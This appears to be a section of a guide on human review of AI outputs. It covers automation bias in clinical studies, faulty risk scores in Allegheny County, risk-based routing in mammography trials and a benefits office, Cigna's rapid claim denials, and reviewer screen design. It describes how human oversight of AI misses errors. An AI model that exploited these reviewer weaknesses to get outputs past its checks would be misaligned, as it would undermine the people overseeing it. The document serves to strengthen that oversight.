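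In the second experiment, 118 physicians assessed a drug that had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated it 67.6 for patients with the favourable label and 47.2 for the rest.

The label affected which patients the physicians treated, and therefore what evidence they collected. The average physician in the second experiment treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 recover. Of the seven or so left untreated, about five recovered. The proportions are the same, but 16 recoveries after treatment are easier to remember than five without it. A benefits office could make the same mistake if it investigated only the claims that its software flagged. It would find errors only in flagged claims, so the software would look accurate.

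Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and nobody had told them the system was experimental. The physicians were recruited through an online survey platform and reported their own profession. Deference explains their treatment decisions better than their ratings, because each physician had seen 60 outcomes before giving the ratings.

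### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

Call workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County decide whether to "screen in" a report of possible abuse or neglect for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condensed hundreds of pieces of administrative data into a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating.

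Some of the tool's live database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020).

Cases with similar displayed scores had different chances of investigation, so the workers were not simply following the screen. Among cases showing a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose true score was higher for investigation, but only about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case, or "accepted for service", in more than half of the underestimated group and 15% of the rest, which suggests that the call workers had noticed real signs of risk. Even when the tool understated a very high risk by more than 12 points, the family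 was as likely to be investigated as if the score had been correct.

Workers were worse at discounting scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of the cases given that label by mistake. The difference is modest, but some of the mislabelled families may have needed a visit for reasons the score didn't measure.

These findings don't give a catch rate, because De-Arteaga and colleagues could tell when the displayed score differed from the intended one, but not when the intended score was wrong about a child. The differences were often small, and the faulty scores were not randomly assigned. Still, trained staff were making real decisions about children, which a laboratory study cannot reproduce.

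Their most important advantage over the participants in the experiments was evidence that didn't pass through the tool. They knew what the caller had said, and they could open the county's data system, where the family's history was still correct. A low score beside a long record of earlier referrals would look odd to anyone who checked both. The doctors in the heart sound experiment could check the AI only against their own hearing.

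The workers had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired afterwards would do as well, but they can't tell from their data. They note that workers had time to inspect the raw data. A county that hired new screeners, trained them on the score and halved their time per call might lose most of the benefit, even if it kept the same rules for overriding the score.

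The doctors in the message simulation missed most of the errors even though they had the patients' own words in front of them, so access to independent evidence can't be the whole explanation. Part of the difference may be that a worker who sees a risk score of 12 still has to decide what to do about the family, whereas a doctor who sees a fluent reply can send it.

The call workers apparently didn't work out that the database queries were broken either, although they made better decisions in individual cases than the score implied. An organisation that relies on frontline staff to correct individual errors shouldn't assume that they will also report a system malfunction.

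### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of a first answer to pull later judgements towards it. Someone who reads "abnormal" before listening for a heart murmur is more inclined to hear one.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* shows automation bias in readings of brain scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 when they could see its false marks. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times.

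Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert, so the attribution may matter little. A supporting citation can make wrong advice much more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians resisted 92% of incorrect advice when no cited source supported it and 35% when one did, although the AI raised their accuracy overall.

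Physicians trained in AI literacy can still be misled by wrong outputs. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of such training, and those who received deliberately flawed suggestions reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced this effect.

### Doubting one's own judgement

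Judging first did not solve the problem in the heart sound experiment, which suggests that anchoring is not the only cause. Reviewers also seem to form an independent view and then abandon it.

Abandoning it can even be reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right about 75% of heart sounds unaided, an invented figure, and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If the two make their mistakes independently and disagree about a sound that is either normal or abnormal, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the doctor is

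(0.75 × 0.04) ÷ (0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.96) ≈ 11%.

So the doctor should defer to the AI. But if the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50%, the same calculation gives the doctor a 75% chance of being right, and the doctor should keep their own answer, even though their skill is the same in both cases. Judging first gives the doctor an opinion of their own, but it doesn't tell them that the 96% accuracy figure is out of date.

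They could have judged whether the system was reliable by counting how often they disagreed with it. This doctor would expect to disagree on two or three recordings in ten with a 96% accurate system, and on seven or eight with a system that was always wrong. But someone who handles cases one at a time, and feels a little less sure of themselves after each disagreement, is unlikely to keep count.

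Other evidence on confidence is mixed. In the mammogram experiment, the inexperienced radiologists did worst when the AI was wrong and were also less confident in their own ratings, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. But the pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* relied on the AI more when they were more confident in the decisions they had made with its help, even though general self-assurance seemed to reduce their reliance. Reviewers' confidence in an answer may come partly from the AI, so asking how sure they are isn't a good test of whether they checked the AI's output.

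### Rare errors

People detect a rare signal less often as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper mainly about the behaviour of AI models, summarises this finding from decades of research on human attention. Biro and colleagues thought something similar had happened in their simulation, where 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less alert to the four bad ones.

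Four errors in 18 is a high rate, and the rate in the mammogram test was higher still. Few organisations would keep a system that was wrong that often, so errors are probably rarer in daily work. That alone could lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of them than in these experiments, although reviewers who have more evidence and real patients may do better.

An obvious failure makes people more alert, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained silent defects, which produced no visible sign of trouble. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they give little reason to expect a benefits office to still be alert two months after a bad incident.

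Results are also hard to interpret when AI errors are rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings by pathologists with AI help. The help corrected a wrong diagnosis 477 times and was followed by a loss of accuracy 32 times. Twelve of those losses met the strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. The low number is good for patients, but it doesn't show that the pathologists were vigilant, because the AI may rarely have been wrong. Twelve harmful adoptions would be about 2% of the AI's errors if it was wrong in 10% of readings, but nearly a quarter if it was wrong in 1%.

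### Omissions

A false statement at least gives the reader something to doubt. A missing question or warning leaves a draft that reads perfectly well.

AI-written text has many of these gaps. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences from AI-generated clinical notes, which found omissions at a rate of 3.45% and fabrications at 1.47%. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails*, which checked patient messages, suggests that people also miss gaps more easily than other errors. The drafts that clinicians used had fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those errors involved subtle clinical reasoning, such as failing to pass on an urgent problem or to tell the patient when to seek help.

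The same thing happens when software flags problems for a person to examine. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, where someone overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The sample was small and chosen to include many AI errors.

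In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader missed 45 cancers across 1,760 readings. The AI had flagged 13 of these, but the second reader dismissed the flags. The first reader had also missed the other 32, so the second reader had no flag to reconsider.

Reviewers can miss errors that are visible on the screen. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the misspelled medicine, and 15 missed the error in the draft about the child with ketoacidosis. That draft's advice about stomach viruses would have suited a child who had one, so a doctor could find the mistake only by going back to the original message and asking what else might be wrong.

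## How should review time be spent when there are too many outputs to check?

In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system drafts 2,000 decisions a day, of which 3% are materially wrong. Eight reviewers each have six hours a day to check the drafts, which gives them 86 seconds per draft, including time to open the file. The catch rates below are also hypothetical.

Whether 86 seconds is enough depends on the task. The EDPS points out that a person can quickly confirm that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is committing an offence. Most benefit decisions are more like the second task.

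### Three ways to spend 48 hours

The number of errors that get past the reviewers is

errors missed = outputs × error rate × (1 − share of wrong outputs reviewed × catch rate).

The office's AI makes 60 errors a day. If reviewers skim every draft and catch 60% of the errors, they miss 24 a day.

They could instead spend four minutes on each draft and get through 720 drafts, or 36% of the total. Suppose the extra time raises their catch rate to 85%. If the office picks the 720 at random, they will contain about 36% of the errors. The office will then miss about 42 errors, most of them in drafts that nobody opened.

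Routing gives the same 720 review slots to the drafts most likely to be wrong. It works better than the quick look only if those drafts contain more than about 71% of the errors.

| Policy | Share of errors reviewed | Catch rate | Errors missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick look at all 2,000 | 100% | 60% | 24 |
| Four minutes on a random 720 | 36% | 85% | 42 |
| Four minutes on 720 routed by risk | 71% | 85% | 24 |
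| The same, with better routing | 90% | 85% | 14 |

The 71% threshold is the quick catch rate divided by the slow one (0.60 ÷ 0.85), so it depends heavily on how good a quick look is, but not on how many drafts there are or how often the AI is wrong. The doctors in the simulated inbox caught only about a third of the bad drafts. If the office's reviewers did no better in 86 seconds, they would miss 40 errors a day. Routing would then catch more errors if the 720 drafts held more than 39% of all errors, only slightly above the 36% expected from picking drafts at random.

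The formula also leaves out mistaken overrides. If reviewers wrongly change 1% of the correct drafts they look at, they make about 19 of these mistakes a day with the quick look, and about seven when they see only the 720 routed drafts, because far fewer of those are correct.

The office could also add reviewers or reduce the AI's error rate. Spending four minutes on every draft would take 23 reviewers. Cutting the error rate from 3% to 2% would reduce the number of errors missed in the quick look from 24 to 16 if reviewers still caught the same share. That is doubtful, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The EDPS warns that organisations may put off this sort of improvement because they expect people to catch the system's mistakes.

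### Estimating which outputs are risky

A routing rule has to rank cases before anyone has read them. Ranking them by the chance of an error isn't enough, because some errors do far more harm than others and some take longer to find. A rough guide is

value of a minute's review = chance the output is wrong × harm if it goes through × catch rate ÷ minutes needed.

Review time should depend on how likely an error is, but also on how severe it would be and whether anyone could undo it. Wrongly stopping someone's rent support could cost them their home before an appeal succeeds. A 2% chance of that error deserves more of a reviewer's time than a 10% chance of a wrong phone number in a letter. The office can set these priorities by type of decision, such as by having a person read every decision to stop a payment. This rule needs no input from the AI, so it works even if the model can't estimate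 its own reliability.

The model's own uncertainty is the obvious signal of how likely an error is. The EDPS recommends that systems give reviewers a confidence score. The score is useful for routing drafts only if it matches how often they are right. For example, about 90% of the drafts marked 90% certain should turn out to be right. An office has to check this on its own cases.

Unfamiliar cases are another warning sign. The EDPS suggests that a benefits system should alert a person when income records conflict with what the claimant declared, or when a claimant describes hardship but has no documents to prove it. Simple checks outside the model can find some of these cases, for example by flagging missing documents or types of claim that the office rarely sees. It would be unwise to rely on the AI to find them, because a system can register high uncertainty and still process the case if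 its designers never built a way to hand it to a person.

### Confident mistakes

Routing by confidence fails when the AI gives a wrong output a high confidence score. Suppose the office's system reads a payslip in euros as if it were in pounds. The figures are complete and consistent, so the draft scores highly and goes out without review. The same thing happens to the next claimant paid in euros. Reviewers who glanced at every draft might have noticed the error by the end of the week, but with this routing they never see these drafts.

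The office's own statistics cover only the drafts that reviewers see, so they won't show which errors the routing misses. A routed queue therefore also needs a random audit, in which reviewers carefully check a random sample of all outputs, including those the rule didn't flag. The office might reserve 36 of its 720 long reviews for this. If 17 of the day's 60 errors are among the unflagged drafts, the audit sample will include one of them about every other day. That protects very few people directly, but over a quarter it gives the governance committee an estimate of what the routing misses. Appeals provide some of the same information, but only about people who appeal. Seeding errors in the review queue tests the reviewers but can't show whether the right cases are reaching them.

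A rule for choosing which cases to review can also work at first and then stop working. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which Google's mammography AI was run on 9,266 cases at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care. The cases differed enough from the earlier data that the team had to recalibrate the system's thresholds. If an office sends every case that scores above 80 to reviewers and the scores drift downwards, reviewers will receive fewer cases and may conclude that the AI has improved.

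### Objections to sampling

The EDPS accepts that organisations making very large numbers of decisions may have to check a sample, but it has serious reservations. Reviewers usually look at sampled decisions after they have taken effect, so an error may already have caused harm by the time anyone finds it. Sampling doesn't protect people whose cases aren't checked, and they have no immediate way to get errors corrected. A wider fault may also go unnoticed in those cases, especially if the system performs badly for a particular group.

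An office can deal with the timing problem by holding each selected draft until a reviewer has finished with it, as the invented office does. It can't do much for the people whose drafts aren't selected. With random selection, 1,280 people a day get no human check, and about 38 of them receive a wrong decision. Giving every draft a quick look treats everyone alike, but reviewers will still miss errors that are too subtle to find in 86 seconds.

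Routing drafts to reviewers by estimated risk misses fewer errors than random selection if the estimates are at all accurate, but it can be less fair to the people it leaves out. Under random selection, each draft has a 36% chance of review, so someone who receives several decisions a year will probably have one checked eventually. Under routing, a claimant whose cases are always rated low-risk may never have one checked.

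The EDPS suggests sampling from different groups so that each is represented, checking more where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, using the findings to improve the system and training, and being open about the method. These measures mostly help future claimants. An easy way to ask for a human review probably matters more to a current claimant whose case isn't sampled.

### How Sweden divided up the mammograms

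Breast screening is the best-tested case of routing by risk. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although the great majority show no cancer and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that roughly a tenth of examinations fell at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For the riskiest 1%, radiologists were instructed to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The 342 examinations that the software failed to process went to ordinary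 double reading.

The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but were instructed to switch on the marks only at the end of their own reading.

Radiologists in the AI group made 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. They found 338 cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 262, or 5.0 per 1,000, in the other group. The rate of false alarms was about the same.

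The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, because detecting more cancers would be less reassuring if screening had missed others. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

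Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, under a headline about fewer missed cancers. The evidence for a reduction is weaker than the headline suggests, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported reading was not worse by 20% or more.

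Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. This difference is harder to explain by chance, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening, some of which might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of the marks, because every woman in the AI group got both. More plausibly, the routing reduced the workload while the scores and marks improved detection, since removing a second reader seems unlikely to have helped find more cancers. If so, an office that copied only the routing could expect to save time but not to find more errors. The trial was also limited to one region and one AI system, and nearly all of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening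 images.

### How Germany did it

PRAIM, a larger German study, kept both readers but changed how they divided their attention. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software labelled the least suspicious examinations "normal" and left a large middle group unlabelled. For the most suspicious 1.5%, an alert called the "safety net" appeared only if a radiologist had read the images and seen nothing wrong. It marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

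Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal, 30 seconds on those without a label and 99 seconds on those in the safety-net group. The safety-net alert appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of those cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the rejected alerts.

| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
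| Design | Women randomly assigned | Radiologists chose when to use AI |
| Lower-risk examinations | One reader instead of two | Two readers |
| Highest-risk examinations | Two readers | Two readers, with an alert if a reader using AI saw nothing |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, with and without AI | 20.9 and 19.4 | 37.4 and 38.3 |
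| Reading workload | 44.2% fewer readings | Total saving not measured |

The figure of 56.7% less work in PRAIM's paper comes from a hypothetical scenario in which no radiologist reads the examinations labelled normal. The researchers couldn't time the radiologists who worked without AI, so they don't know how much time the system saved.

Its detection figures also need more caution than MASAI's. Some radiologists used the AI software for the "normal" examinations and then switched to their usual viewer for the difficult ones, partly because the AI viewer had no zoom function at first. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted their analysis for this, and several checks supported the adjustment, but random assignment would have avoided the problem. Vara, which makes the software, also took part in the study. About 60% of the extra cancers, which numbered one per 1,000 women, were ductal carcinoma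 in situ, an early form that doesn't always become invasive. In MASAI, about 30% of the extra cancers (23 of 76) were in situ.

PRAIM shows how well risk scores can concentrate the cases reviewers most need to see. The AI labelled 56.7% of all examinations normal, and those examinations contained only 45 of the 2,881 cancers that radiologists found. The remaining 43% of examinations therefore contained more than 98% of the detected cancers. The invented office needs its riskiest 36% to contain 71% of the errors, which looks modest by comparison.

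The 45 cancers found in examinations labelled normal are only the ones that somebody noticed. Radiologists found 20 among 154,891 such examinations read with AI and 25 among 107,164 read without it, nearly twice the rate. The numbers are small and the radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI, so the difference may be due to chance or to that choice. It is also what we would expect if the label led radiologists to look less carefully.

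A benefits office would probably struggle to match these results. Vara's developers trained and validated their models on more than two million images, and they knew from biopsies and later screening rounds which ones showed cancer. Few offices ever learn which of their accepted decisions were wrong.

### Going without a reader

Some programmes may go further and let AI clear low-risk examinations without a radiologist. In PRAIM's hypothetical scenario, this raised detection by 16.7% and cut recalls by 15%. A prospective study published in March 2026 tried a similar approach on real examinations. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists read only about a third of them, and that detection rose by 15% but recalls also rose by nearly 15%. The workflows differed, so the newer result doesn't refute the scenario, but it shows why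 a simulated saving isn't enough to justify removing radiologists from these readings.

MASAI's compromise, in which every examination gets at least one reader and the riskiest get more, would suit many offices better. The invented office could spend four minutes on its 424 riskiest drafts and 45 seconds on each of the others. Suppose the 424 contain 55% of the errors, and the catch rate in 45 seconds is 45%. Reviewers then catch

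0.55 × 0.85 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 67%

of the errors and miss 20 a day, four fewer than with the quick look. No claimant goes entirely unchecked, and a confident mistake by the AI still has some chance of meeting a person.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The insurer Cigna also used software to sort cases for its doctors, but gave them almost no time to review the cases the software selected. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, citing internal company documents, reported in March 2023 that Cigna doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022. At the reported average of 1.2 seconds per request, the doctors spent about 100 hours in total, whereas four minutes per request would have taken about 20,000 hours.

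The process, known as PxDx, checked each claim against Cigna's list of the diagnoses for which it considered a given test or treatment necessary. If the diagnosis wasn't listed, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed off denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

One of those denials was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. Another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna itself estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

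Cigna told the reporters that their account was "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) said PxDx was code-matching software that used neither AI nor an algorithm. It said the software covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after patients had received them, so nobody went without care. In a longer reply, Cigna added that 94% of the claims it checked this way were paid automatically, that doctors could resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and that its medical directors did review the mismatches. Neither statement gives a different figure for the time the directors spent on review.

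Whether or not PxDx counts as AI, its human review raises the same problem. By Cigna's account, claims that matched went straight to payment and doctors saw only those the company might refuse, which is quite a sensible way to route them. The doctors reviewed every proposed denial, but when a doctor doesn't open the patient's file, the catch rate in the formula is close to zero for any mistake that only the file would reveal.

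A federal judge in California has taken a similar view of the signature. Patients who sued Cigna pointed out that their insurance plan required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its process met this requirement. In March 2025 the judge rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", as Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. He rejected other parts of the case and found that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing. He accepted Cigna's evidence that PxDx had not denied their claims, which the plaintiffs had called speculative but had not countered with evidence of their own. The remaining dispute has yet to reach trial, and a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in the US District Court, Eastern District of California, showed both sides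 still collecting evidence in August 2026.

Cigna allowed more time for requests to approve treatment in advance. A later ProPublica investigation, reposted by PNHP, found that the company's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for each request, the same as the long review in the invented office. Medical directors complained that they couldn't review the cases properly in that time.

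## What should a busy clinician or caseworker see before accepting an output?

A good screen puts the evidence next to the claim it bears on and leaves out most other things. A reviewer with four minutes per case can check much more if they don't spend three of them looking for the file.

Two example outputs need checking. In one, the AI suggests a change of diet to the woman with constant nausea. In the other, from the invented benefits office, the AI recommends cutting a claimant's housing support because monthly earnings have risen to £1,400. But the payslip shows €1,400, which is about £1,200.

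| On the screen | Reply to the patient | Benefits recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The claim that matters most | The reflux drug is causing the nausea, so a change of diet should help | Earnings are £1,400 a month, so the payment should fall |
| The source beside it | Her whole message, and the drug's entry in her record | A picture of the payslip line, including the € sign |
| Missing or conflicting data | No pregnancy status on record, and the draft asks no questions | Currency field blank, employer's address in Ireland |
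| Known limits | Drafts about symptoms often leave out follow-up questions | Nobody has tested the system on foreign payslips |
| Buttons | Send, edit, discard, ask for help | Accept, edit, reject, ask for help |

### Choosing what goes on the screen

Reviewers should first see the claim that would do the most harm if it were false. The office can specify this claim for each type of decision, so that the AI doesn't determine which of its own claims gets checked. In a benefits case it is usually the figure that changes the payment, and in a message to a patient it is the advice the patient will act on.

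Ratings from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, support checking medicines, diagnoses and instructions first. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to rate errors in AI-drafted visit notes by the harm they could do if nobody corrected them. Errors rated near the top of the scale included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed, and a false statement that the patient had diabetes. An irrelevant remark about the patient's ability to use a computer was rated near the bottom.

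Reviewers also seem to dislike giving everything equal attention. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers. Many went through the answers one by one and said this felt ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to check borderline marks or areas where they thought the AI was weak. The workshops didn't measure whether they caught more errors that way.

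The list of missing data has to come from outside the draft, because an AI that omits a question about pregnancy won't list pregnancy as missing. A clinic could set a rule that displays pregnancy status whenever a woman of childbearing age sends a message about nausea. There is little direct evidence for including such a list. The case for it rests on how often AI text leaves things out and how poorly people notice the omissions.

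Reviewers should see the known limits that apply to the case in front of them. The doctors in the heart sound experiment knew that the system was 96% accurate overall, but that didn't help them judge a particular recording. General warnings don't help much more. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people received AI advice with a permanent disclaimer, with the uncertain words highlighted, or with the answer only implied. Each method reduced overreliance in some settings, but none reliably helped people judge when to rely on the AI, and some participants became more confident after judging badly. Designers can remove an "AI can make mistakes" banner that appears on every page. The warning about foreign payslips should appear only when the employer is abroad or the currency is missing.

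The four buttons should be the same size and equally easy to reach, with none selected in advance. People correct fewer AI errors when correcting takes extra effort, so a screen that needs one click to accept and six to reject will probably produce more false acceptances. "Ask for help" is for the doctor who suspects something is wrong but can't work out what in 40 seconds, and who would otherwise have to choose between two answers they don't believe in.

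A confidence score such as "94% confident" is better used to route outputs than displayed beside the claim, where it may lead the reviewer to skip checking it. Drafts should also be short. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-drafted replies were generally longer than the ones clinicians wrote. The AI's explanation of its output should be left out, at least until the reviewer asks for it.

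### Why explanations have helped so little

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested whether people catch more errors when they can see the AI's reasons. In the study, 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician saw five cases without a recommendation and 12 with one. A third of the recommendations were deliberately bad.

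Some recommendations came with no explanation, and some with an uninformative statement that they were based on diagnosis codes. Others came with four facts from the patient's history, or with experts' rules of thumb for prescribing. Five specialists had rated the possible drugs, and clinicians received a score from 0 to 1 for how well their choices matched those ratings.

| What the clinician saw | Average score |
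|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Correct recommendation (all versions) | 0.384 |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong recommendation, empty explanation | 0.311 |
| Wrong recommendation, four facts from the history | 0.262 |
| Wrong recommendation, prescribing rules | 0.327 |

Of the four versions of wrong advice, only the one with facts from the history lowered scores significantly below the unaided level. The scores with those facts (0.262) and with no explanation (0.298) are too close to show that the facts made wrong advice more harmful, but the facts clearly didn't protect clinicians from it. Clinicians were also about as confident in their choices after wrong advice as after no advice, so their confidence gave them no sign that they were doing worse.

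In one case, the bad recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease. Four true facts about the patient's depression could make the drug look reasonable without drawing attention to the heart disease.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations that should have revealed when an AI was biased. Clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. A standard AI with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A systematically biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not restore it.

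Those explanations marked the parts of the image that the AI had used. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how, in some cases, they pointed to low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. This flaw was visible on the screen, but to recognize it, a clinician had to know that a highlighted bone was a bad sign.

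Explanations may also add little when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a visual explanation brought it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 clinicians diagnose lung disease with an AI whose explanations were shown as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Each format was tested with a more reliable and a less reliable version of the AI. The format had no significant effect on accuracy, although clinicians trusted highlighted text most and preferred it. Flowcharts took the longest to use (106 seconds on average, compared with 88 for tables), and clinicians found decision trees the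 least demanding.

The test was probably too easy to show whether the format affects accuracy. Clinicians chose from three possible diagnoses and were right 97.5% of the time with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one, so a format could not have helped much. Still, a hospital that chose its screen by asking doctors which one they trusted would have learned nothing about errors.

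### What a readable rationale does to the reviewer

A reviewer who reads a rationale usually asks whether it makes sense, but wrong outputs often come with reasons that do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also cites studies in which people treated a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as evidence of accuracy. Sánchez more cautiously notes that the studies in his review did not directly test whether fluent AI text makes automation bias worse.

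How much a piece of evidence should reassure a reviewer depends on how often it would look just as good beside a wrong output:

odds that the output is right, after looking = odds before × (chance the evidence looks good if the output is right ÷ chance it looks good if the output is wrong).

Suppose 90% of an AI's recommendations are right, and it gives a convincing rationale for 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. Reading a convincing rationale then raises the chance that a recommendation is right from 90% to only 90.5%. The reviewer has spent 20 seconds and learned almost nothing about whether the recommendation is right, but probably feels that they have checked it.

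Now suppose the reviewer compares the claim with the payslip instead. If the two match for 98% of right recommendations and 20% of wrong ones, a match raises the chance that the recommendation is right to about 98%, and a mismatch lowers it to 18%. All these figures are invented, but they illustrate why designers should give the source the space they tend to give the rationale.

### Citations and source passages

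Research findings on citations appear to conflict. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a large controlled experiment in which explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. In the experiment on false reliance, however, a cited source made physicians far more likely to accept wrong advice.

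A likely reason is that citations help people who open them, while everyone else takes them as another sign that somebody has done the checking. Showing the cited passage, already open at the right line, reduces the difference between the two groups.

The passage also has to support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 5–18% of the web links in AI answers didn't work and that 3–13% were invented. Models that gave more links didn't give more reliable ones. A short program can test whether a link works, but *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) points out that real sources cited for claims they don't support are more common and harder to detect. A caseworker may therefore see a real regulation beside a recommendation based on a misreading of it.

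*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a version of this built for summaries of long medical records. Clicking any sentence opens the original note beside the summary, scrolls to the matching line and highlights it. The 46 medical students and doctors who tried it gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100, and several said they normally had to search the whole note.

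The study measured how much people liked the interface, not how many errors they caught, and one of the researchers works for the company behind it. The matching method is also a weak point. The software finds the source sentence closest in meaning to the summary and counts the match as verified if the similarity is above a set threshold. Phrases such as "moderate aortic stenosis" and "severe aortic stenosis" would score as very similar. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports an AI summary that substituted one for the other. A green tick would discourage doctors from clicking through to the source, where they would see the difference.

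### When an interruption is worth its time

Designers can also slow the reviewer down. A ten-second pause before every acceptance would take 5.6 hours a day across the invented office's 2,000 drafts, or 12% of its review time. If the pause applied only to the 60 or so decisions a day that stop someone's payment, it would take ten minutes.

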